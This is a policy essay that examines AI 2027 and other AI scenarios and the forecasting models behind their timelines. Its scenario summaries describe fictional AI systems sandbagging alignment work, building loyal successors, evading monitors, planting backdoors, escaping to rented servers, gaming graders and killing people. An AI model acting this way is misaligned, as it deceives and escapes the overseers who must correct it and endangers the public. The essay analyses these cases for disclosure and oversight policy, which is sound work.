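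According to a footnote in AI 2027, safety researchers had for years called automated AI research the most important dangerous capability. They feared that a company using AI internally to automate research would speed up so much that people could no longer follow what was happening or make it safe. OpenBrain reverses their argument, treating the same danger "as a reason not to inform the public".

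AI 2027 combines the decision not to sell Agent-2 with the decision not to tell legislators about it, but a law could separate them. Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and evade capture, which is a good reason to keep it off the market but a much weaker reason to hide its existence from legislators. Anthropic separated the two decisions when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale but published a description of it. A statute could leave the release decision to the company and still require it to report any model it judges too dangerous to sell.

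The objection that such a report would show thieves what is worth stealing has some force in general, but not in AI 2027, where Chinese intelligence has had people inside OpenBrain for years. Withholding the report there would keep the news from Congress, customers and allies, but not from China.

AI 2027 lists the members of the silo, the small group with full knowledge of Agent-2. It includes 200 OpenBrain staff, of whom 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment, the attempt to give an AI the goals its makers intend. It also includes 50 government officials: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute. All 50 work for the executive branch, and the list includes no members of Congress, judges or foreign officials.

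OpenBrain briefs government officials out of self-interest. The executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them", and it might find out anyway and be annoyed. Good relations also bring help with security and less red tape. A company with these motives can choose what to emphasise. In February, the officials are mostly interested in how well Agent-2 can hack.

China steals the model that month. According to an appendix, the thieves use an insider's credentials to enter 25 servers and take 4 percent of the weights from each. They move the file, about 2.5 terabytes, out of the building in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects the transfer too late to stop it. The White House had just decided against nationalising OpenBrain and settled for stricter security terms in the company's defence contract. After the theft, the administration adds military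 and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. It also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, but the attacks do no serious immediate damage.

### Agent-3 and the promise to Britain

Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and can do all of OpenBrain's coding. Because the company expects to keep it in-house, the safety team puts less work into preventing misuse by customers and concentrates on whether the model has picked up goals of its own, a reasonable focus for an internal system. The team can't settle this question. Agent-3 becomes less likely to fabricate data as training goes on, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

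By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of OpenBrain's new model in a briefing. Britain has seen nothing, because OpenBrain promised to share models with the British AI institute only before external deployment. British officials don't know about the model, and OpenBrain hasn't broken its promise. The European Union is in the same position because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. Kwon and Casper trace this weakness to product law.

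Simply adding "before internal deployment" to the agreement might not be enough. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day, so there is no finished model to hand over. British testers who examined it in early January would have seen a noticeably weaker model than the one China stole in February. A workable agreement would probably need a different trigger for testing, such as a regular date or a test score above some threshold, and a right for testers to return and test again.

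Independent testers have a related problem, because the model they evaluate is not the one doing OpenBrain's research. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and less capable than the full Agent-3 used for research. Outside evaluators get the smaller model a week before launch, and one of them trains it further on public data about biological weapons. It then appears frighteningly good at guiding amateurs. OpenBrain releases it anyway because the safeguards hold as long as the model stays on the company's servers. The evaluators' work is useful, but it covers only the product. Customers have good reason to think Agent-3-mini is the frontier, since OpenBrain has just told them it has reached AGI.

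Security measures also remove some of the people who might have corrected that impression. The defence contract requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and staff who sympathise with AI safety, the last "for fear that they might whistleblow". One spy, who is not a Chinese national, passes the screening and keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

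### Agent-4 and the newspaper

In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. The company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, an estimate that depends on the progress multipliers examined in the next section. At that rate, an outsider whose information is a month old is about four years behind, measured by the earlier pace of progress.

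In AI 2027, Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, the company that built it. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it sees the company's rules much as a chief executive sees tiresome regulations. OpenBrain has asked it to help design its successor, and it plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4.

Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds two clues that Agent-4 may be misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage those tasks. Probes that roughly indicate what a model is processing also detect the topics of deception and AI takeover when Agent-4's work has nothing to do with them. Neither clue is conclusive, and the probes produce false alarms. The alignment researchers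 write a memo making the case for concern.

In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress also learns of it from the press, and subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Allied governments discover that Washington had been placating them with "glimpses of obsolete models".

AI 2027 explains that Congress and the courts couldn't stop OpenBrain because they were too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. Only the last reason follows from who was allowed into the silo. Congress had the power to issue subpoenas in January but didn't know there was anything to ask about. A standing duty to brief a few members, as American intelligence agencies have for covert action, would have given Congress nine months' notice, although nothing in the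 story suggests that it would have used the time well.

The leak behind the October story depends on a lot of luck. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system as capable as Agent-4. Even after the monitors catch it, the public finds out only because researchers put their worries in writing and someone who got through the security screening risks leaking them.

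The AI Futures Project lists eight takeaways alongside a short summary of the scenario. The last is that, as superintelligence approaches, "the public will likely be unaware of the best AI capabilities". The group expects the gap between internal and public capabilities to grow as AI takes over the research, and secrecy may widen it further. A few executives and officials would then make pivotal decisions with little oversight. The speed of research may be hard for any government to control, but a law can change how soon outsiders hear of a system and how much they hear.

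### Two votes of six to four

After the leak, the White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. It tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but that the government has fixed this. The committee must then decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally. The worried researchers want to stop, while their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. No rule about releasing models would apply to this decision, because nobody is proposing to release Agent-4.

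In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is an excellent adviser, and within months senior officials depend on it. By 2029, the American and Chinese systems have negotiated a peace treaty that secretly serves the two AIs. In 2030, their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

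In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question the copies separately, catch them in contradictions and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is much less capable but reasons in English that people can read. The President uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the other leading American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and the United States comes out ahead in a settlement with China.

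If two committee members changed their minds, one vote would become the other. AI 2027 evidently presents the decision as close, and the comparison also shows how few people make it. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers do much of the good, and they get access because a scandal has frightened the committee into asking for help.

Even the hopeful ending involves secrecy. When a smaller version of a superhuman model is released to the public in May 2028, it has instructions to improve public feeling about AI, and nobody tells the public about them. During that year's election campaign, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, and he alludes to a group of experts without giving details. When his opponent calls for congressional control, he replies that Congress would be too slow. In its summary, the AI Futures Project labels this outcome "OpenBrain Committee takeover". AI 2027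 favors slowing down over racing but does not recommend either path, and it refers readers to an opinion article on AI transparency for an idea of what it would recommend.

### How the authors wrote it

*AI 2027* uses the step-by-step method of Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again, many times. This process produced the ending in which the committee carries on. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and it too went through several versions.

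In the roughly 25 tabletop exercises, the person playing the President or the Chinese leadership decided what that character did and could depart from the expected story, whereas a lone author can make a character do whatever the plot needs. AI 2027 credits the exercises with forcing a much more concrete treatment than these questions usually get. More than 100 people also commented on the work.

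Neither the exercises nor the rewriting could do much to check the central premise, that an AI able to automate research will exist. If an exercise begins with such an AI, the players may learn how governments would react to it, but they have already assumed that it exists. Each new draft was the one that the same few people found more plausible than the last, so the final version records their judgment with the inconsistencies removed.

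AI 2027 bases its story up to the end of 2026 largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and its authors consider that part much better grounded than the rest. In the story, AI then goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within 2027. The authors call this pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the same events might take ten weeks or five years. Five years would include at least one presidential election and give Congress time to hold hearings and pass a law, while ten weeks might not be enough for even one hearing.

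From October 2027 onwards, AI 2027 includes AI systems more capable than any person, and it compares predicting what they would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It calls the whole project an "impossible task", like forecasting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but considers it worth attempting for the same reason that the American military simulates wars over Taiwan.

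### What a story can show, and the odds of a long one

Scenarios are useful for finding gaps in rules. One believable case in which a company keeps its promise and the other side learns nothing is enough to show that "before deployment" is a bad trigger. *AI 2027* provides such a case, which would remain a good example even if the events never happened. Writing month by month also exposes missing steps. People can propose that the government "oversee" frontier AI without working out the details, but a scenario writer has to decide which officials are involved, who invited them, what they see and what they can do if they object. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned that nobody has a crystal ball, but recommended the scenario partly because he thought such writing could "help notice important questions".

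Readers can't learn from a scenario how likely its events are. Each added detail is another thing that could turn out wrong, yet it often makes the story more convincing. People tend to judge a detailed account more probable than a single claim within it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In AI 2027, a company automates coding in 2027, keeps its best system to itself and loses an earlier one to Chinese thieves. A later system turns against its makers, the monitors catch it, an employee tells the press, and a divided committee decides what to do. If each of these seven steps had an 80 percent chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all seven would be about 21 percent. The 80 percent figure is only illustrative, and it is generous for several of the steps. At 70 percent a step, the chance falls to about 8 percent. The full scenario has many more than seven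 steps, so the chance of it all happening as written must be tiny.

AI 2027 doesn't dispute this, and describes its story as "one of many possible futures". The team says it explored many other branches and isn't attached to this one, and it offered prizes for the best alternatives. The reply is sound up to a point, because the important conclusions need only a few of the story's steps. The public would be months behind a company's best system if the company automated coding and then kept the result to itself. With the same invented numbers, the chance of that is 64 percent. The public could also fall behind in ways the story leaves out, for example if the automation happened in 2030. Neither the theft nor the leak is necessary, and without them Congress would know even less.

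*AI 2027* presents only two endings, which share every event up to October 2027 and both reach superintelligence soon afterwards. In neither ending does AI progress stall or the automated researchers turn out to be mediocre. Readers have to consult the authors' separate forecasts to see how likely they consider such outcomes.

Readers also misunderstood the title. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can easily differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of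 AGI by the end of that year is only 30 percent, and the median is 2029.

The note was a clarification rather than a retreat, since the original text had already called 2027 only "one of the most likely years" for a superhuman coder. Still, the team should have expected readers to take the year in the scenario's title as its prediction. The difference matters to officials because a 30 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would justify preparing at once, but it would be a poor basis for policies that make sense only if AGI arrives by then.

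### Clymer's two years to takeover

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. It also follows a fictional American company, OpenEye, whose model U3 becomes very good at AI research and turns against its makers. U3 starts a war between the United States and China and releases engineered pathogens, and a small number of people survive.

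Clymer's story is mainly about the takeover itself, and is far less useful than *AI 2027* to someone drafting a disclosure rule. *AI 2027* includes many agencies, committees and allies, and gives a reason why each one knows or doesn't know what is happening. The similarity between the two plots is weak evidence that either is right. Clymer and Kokotajlo belong to the same fairly small community of AI safety researchers and had read many of the same arguments, so they were likely to imagine similar disasters.

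### Five European futures, one of them a plateau

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, instead presents five scenarios with two endings each. AI progress slows down in one of the five. The set is meant for policymakers who have to decide without knowing which kind of future they are in.

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI, rather than with a plot, and reduced the factors to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. Others are whether anyone has found a reliable way to align very capable systems, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether at least 20 countries and regions have agreed on binding limits. The team took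 the 512 possible combinations of answers, discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

This makes it harder to forget a whole class of futures, but the team still had to use judgment when filtering them. It dropped worlds with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse, explaining that such worlds were not unlikely, only less relevant to policy. Readers therefore can't estimate odds by counting scenarios. If three of the five involve AI speeding up its own development, that doesn't mean the chance of that happening is 60 percent. The Centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, so critics making the conjunction objection have no stated probability to dispute, and officials have no guidance on how to divide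 a budget among the five futures.

In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data, and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the tasks. The leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors pull out, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. Secret internal systems hardly matter because the best ones are not much better than what people have on their phones.

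In the other ending, the run succeeds and the danger comes from openness. Rivals poach FrontierAI's researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later an open-weight company publishes a comparable model with safeguards, and by December a research collective has broken them. Criminals use the result to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. A government that had focused on learning about internal models would have had some warning, but no way to recall a file already all over the internet.

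The scenario called Diplomacy covers the gap between internal and public models in the most detail. FrontierAI shares an internal model with the American government's AI testing centre, which delays its release and then approves it in stages. FrontierAI releases it to the public as Nova in September 2027. But months earlier, while helping engineers improve security, Nova had planted backdoors in the company's systems, and the pre-release review had not found them. After the launch, a user tells one copy to make money fast. The copy finds a backdoor, spreads to rented servers and collects about $140,000 through scams and theft before FrontierAI and the authorities shut it down.

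The incident frightens governments into cooperating. In February 2029, EthosAI, the most cautious American developer, asks the United States and China to ban models above a certain capability, including internal ones, because people could lose control of a system while it is still in training. The two leaders agree only to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, and do not ban internal development. They choose this because it keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists and because each side can check that the other complies, whereas neither trusts the other to halt research.

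In the more pessimistic of the two endings, this agreement does a lot of harm. Companies keep building better systems that the law forbids them to release. Safety institutes outside America and academic laboratories can test their ideas only on older models, which may not be capable enough to hide deception. By mid-2031 FrontierAI has a system with the research intuition of a specialist scientist in most fields, and enough chips to run tens of thousands of copies. The safety treaty keeps outsiders uninformed, as a company's secrecy does in *AI 2027*. Anyone who proposes limiting the release of dangerous models should probably also say who will be able to examine the models that stay inside the companies.

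In Take-off, the fastest scenario by Özcan and colleagues, FrontierAI also holds a model back for a more ordinary reason, which is that it doesn't have enough chips both to serve its customers and to run its own research. It keeps the new model for internal use and skips the time-consuming safeguards that a public product would need. Before the end of 2027 it releases a different model and claims AGI, but most people don't know that the released model is already five months out of date. A rule that applied only when a company withheld a model as dangerous wouldn't cover this case.

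Parts of the European set are not independent of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts, and the Centre used the AI 2027 project's estimates of available computing power as an upper bound for its own. The Arms Race scenario includes a secret government project known to a siloed group of 200 people, a Chinese theft of model weights and a Chinese research zone beside a power station, all of which have close counterparts in *AI 2027*. Because the two teams had documented contact, their agreement on such details should count for little more than one opinion. *AI 2027* had much less influence on The Plateau and on Big AI, a scenario in which three companies become so indispensable that they can bully the European Union into weakening its laws.

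Having several scenarios lets an official test the same rule in each. For example, a duty to tell the government about powerful internal systems would reveal in Take-off that FrontierAI had stopped releasing its best work. In the quiet ending of the Plateau, it would impose little burden and reveal little. In Arms Race, companies would be reporting to the same government that runs the secret project, so the public would not learn of it any sooner. They find out about the American effort when the President of the European Commission hints at it in an angry speech.

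## The calculations behind the predicted speed-up

The dates in *AI 2027* come from two forecasts that the team published with the story. The first estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, and the second estimates how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence. For both, the forecasters chose a range for each uncertain quantity and ran a simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. Most of the ranges came from the forecasters' own judgment, so the results are less precise than they look.

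### The ladder of multipliers

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. It gives each later milestone an AI R&D progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. It also estimates how long human researchers would need for each step without AI help.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date | Date in the story |
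|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (15 percent chance of none) | March 2027, assumed | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The calendar time for a step is roughly the human-only time divided by the multiplier. Four years of human work would take about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and two months at 25. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the step, so the predicted time falls between the two, with a simulated median of just under four months.

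The four years are an average over several guesses about what a superhuman coder would still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 15 percent chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25 percent chance that engineers would only have to build new training exercises, which might take two years. The remaining 60 percent covers two harder cases, each taking about five years. In one, training needs too much computing power until someone finds better algorithms. In the other, the company needs a scientific discovery.

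The estimates for the higher steps are much less certain. For the last step, the 80 percent range runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work, so the median of 95 years is not very informative. The 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In the story, it arrives in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median.

By definition, a company with a superhuman coder could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the coder as it has researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding as a whole would go about 100 times as fast. The superhuman coder's multiplier is only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland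 based the superhuman researcher's multiplier of 25 mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical companies.

The team gave different speed-ups even for the first milestone: 4 in the story, 5 in the takeoff forecast, and a median of 8.5 from Lifland in the other forecast.

All these multipliers apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. If algorithms improve four times as fast and computing power grows at its usual speed, simple averaging gives an overall speed-up of (4 + 1) ÷ 2, or 2.5. *AI 2027* gives roughly 2 for this case and 5 for a multiplier of 10, so it seems to halve the multiplier and leave out the contribution from hardware. The difference hardly matters for larger multipliers, since a multiplier of 25 gives 13 by averaging and 12.5 by halving.

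A large multiplier also doesn't mean that progress stays that fast for long. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached physical limits in five to ten years, the AI would reach them in 18 to 37 days. The figure of 2,000 describes how quickly a company would use up the remaining improvements, and nobody knows how many remain.

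### Dating the superhuman coder

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods to predict when the superhuman coder will arrive. Both depend on METR's measure of a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The forecast uses a success rate of 80 percent. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that.

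The first method extends this trend from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 to one long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years, because METR's tasks are in some ways easier than real work, while another forecaster put it at six weeks. The forecasters then added some months for making the system fast and cheap, and shortened the total to account for the help AI would give researchers along the way.

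The second method, which the team preferred, starts with a forecast of when models will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for the gaps between such tests and real work. For example, an engineer at an AI company may have to change a huge body of code without the clear instructions and automatic scoring that come with a benchmark task. The central estimates for the gaps add up to about two years.

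*Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a post by some of the forecasters who took part, lists medians between 2027 and 2032 from this second method. After allowing for factors outside the model, such as government intervention or a war over Taiwan, the forecasters gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. All three are between one and six years later than the story's date of March 2027.

### A curve that reaches infinity

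In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast, after going through both its text and its code. Titotal's main objection was to the shape of the curve. In nearly half the simulations, the forecasters assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. If this continues forever, the total time never exceeds 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), by which point the horizon is infinite.

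The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon, counting 2,000 working hours as a year and not adjusting for AI helping with research.

| Horizon at the start | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

A model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can't do anything useful, yet starting the accelerating curve there instead of at 15 minutes delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only eight months. The same change adds more than 13 years on the steady curve. So titotal had good grounds for saying that the accelerating curve produces an early date almost regardless of how capable today's models are.

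This applies only to the runs that use the accelerating curve. When a reader put 15 nanoseconds into the actual simulation, the most likely date stayed in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs used other curves.

The forecasters argue in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that one shouldn't change the starting horizon while holding everything else fixed. If doublings get easier as models become more capable, a much weaker model should have a much slower first doubling. On their curve, a model with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling, so the absurd result disappears.

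I find nothing wrong with that answer as far as it goes.

The date still depends almost as much on the 10 percent, though, which was a guess that the original model held fixed in every run. The ten-year horizon would arrive after 51 months with 5 percent and after 28 months with 15 percent.

The forecasters have two reasons for expecting acceleration. The first is that an AI better than people at every coding task, however long, would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve must eventually shoot upwards. The second is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialist knowledge. A model that can manage a one-year project may therefore need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

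The first reason shows that the curve must bend at some point, but not that it was already bending at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months, and he concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. Even so, the forecasters said they should have given the accelerating curve more weight than the original 45 percent. On the other side, titotal showed that several quite different curves fit METR's eleven data points, and the forecasters agreed. Two of those curves fit about equally well, yet by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

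titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had made research slower in 2022 than having no AI at all. This turned out to be a bug. The model had to fill in the multipliers between about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code gave 3.06, but Lifland had meant it to give 1.87. The simulated companies were therefore getting far too much help from AI that was still mediocre. Fixing this alone moved the median back by nine months.

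Some other faults were in the presentation. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered by hand. A widely shared graph of the accelerating trend didn't come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative.

The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections, together with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median on the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

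titotal concluded that people shouldn't base important decisions on such a model and should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that a plan which holds up under uncertainty has to cover early arrival too. They are right that a 30 percent chance would still be a reason to prepare. But an official who had relied on the original figure would have thought the event more likely than not, because of mistakes that an outsider found in his or her spare time.

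### The rebuilt model

In December 2025 the team replaced both forecasts with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first stage leads to the model's first milestone, an automated coder that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second stage automates "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The third covers what happens once AI does all the research.

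With Lifland's central estimates, the old model's accelerating curve gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. The five extra years came from several changes:

- About two years came from giving early AI systems less credit for speeding up research. The old model had also ignored diminishing returns, so it treated each further improvement in software as no harder to find than the last.
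- About one year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out.
- The last year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Most of the delay therefore came from changes the team could have made in April 2025.

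Over about three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made the model less dependent on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They conceded that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They now preferred to measure coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it.

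A simple version of the new method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

This calculation contains no built-in infinity, so it avoids titotal's main objection. Its weak point is the estimate of the present speed-up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. METR considered its own estimate too low because of who had agreed to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, the calculation gives May 2029 for a present speed-up of 1.2 and September 2027 for one of 4.

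The team also measured actual progress against the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### Does each improvement make the next one faster?

A superhuman coder or researcher would speed up AI progress once, but an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a simple economic model to examine whether software improvements alone could cause one, without additional chips.

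The predicted speed-up depends on r, the researchers' name for the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Better software also lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, so doubling software quality doubles the workforce.

If r is 0.7, each doubling of software quality takes about 2.7 times as much work as the one before. The workforce has only doubled, so the next doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. If r is 1.3, each doubling takes about 1.7 times as much work, and the doubled workforce finishes it in about 0.85 times as long. The table starts from an assumed six months for the first doubling.

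| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.7 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Third | 10.9 months | 4.4 months |

When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, progress accelerates. At 1.3, the doubling times shrink in the same way as in titotal's 10 percent curve, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 41 months, but software would reach some physical limit first. If r is below 1, progress can still surge when AI takes over the research, but the surge fades.

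Forethought estimates r by comparing the rate of software improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. It finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Aschenbrenner's rougher figures, a hundredfold gain in efficiency from a tenfold increase in staff, would make r equal to 2.

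The most serious objection to the argument is that some of the progress in Forethought's comparison may have come from a growing supply of chips, a weakness it shares with Aschenbrenner's. If people and computing power contribute equally to research, doubling the researchers without adding chips raises useful effort by a factor of only 1.4. An r of 1.3 would then behave like 0.65, and the explosion would die out.

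Forethought accepts that a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments, and that training each new generation of AI could take months. It expects both to slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways round them, since better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. Better algorithms help more if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, because those models come to need less computing power and the same chips can run more experiments. If researchers have to test every idea on models near the frontier, an experiment will use about as many chips as before.

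The calculation in the AI Futures Model centers on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. A company short of chips gains little from writing code even faster, but it can get more out of each experiment if its AI chooses better ones. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up after full automation was assumed to take about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, with Lifland's central estimates and counting only improvements in taste, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they sped up at least as quickly as in the old model.

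In December 2025, Lifland's central estimates implied that better research taste alone would not sustain an explosion, though growth in computing power could still keep progress fast. He put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year at 30 percent, and within three years at 60 percent. The story reaches superintelligence nine months after a superhuman coder, a somewhat more advanced starting point than an automated coder. The August 2026 update added the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely, although Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI was acquiring research taste.

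### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In September 2026, Kokotajlo told senators that he saw about a 50 percent chance of AI doing the whole research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). That estimate was out of date six weeks later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. They describe this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

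Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. By their calculation, this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At 1.3 times, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the five-month lead would probably vanish. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the news urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusion.

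Other forecasters expect a longer wait, but often for a different event. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in late November. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports their estimates for an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel gives his own view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The oldest estimates below come from a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites.

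| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows down | Likely in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI beyond any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median of 2047 |
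| AI academics, 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | Median of 2116 |

The academics' two medians are 69 years apart, although the events sound almost the same. Wording can evidently matter as much as the choice of expert. Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2028 are 12 years apart, but on the one event that both men estimated, their figures were 20 percent and something over 50 percent. Patel noted that they agreed this was not a huge difference, and that either figure called for a serious plan.

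The most relevant date for rules on internal AI systems is when a company can first automate its own research. That could happen long before AI automates most other work, so Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is little help to a legislator deciding how soon such rules are needed. His estimate of a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more useful, because the explosion would have to begin inside a company.

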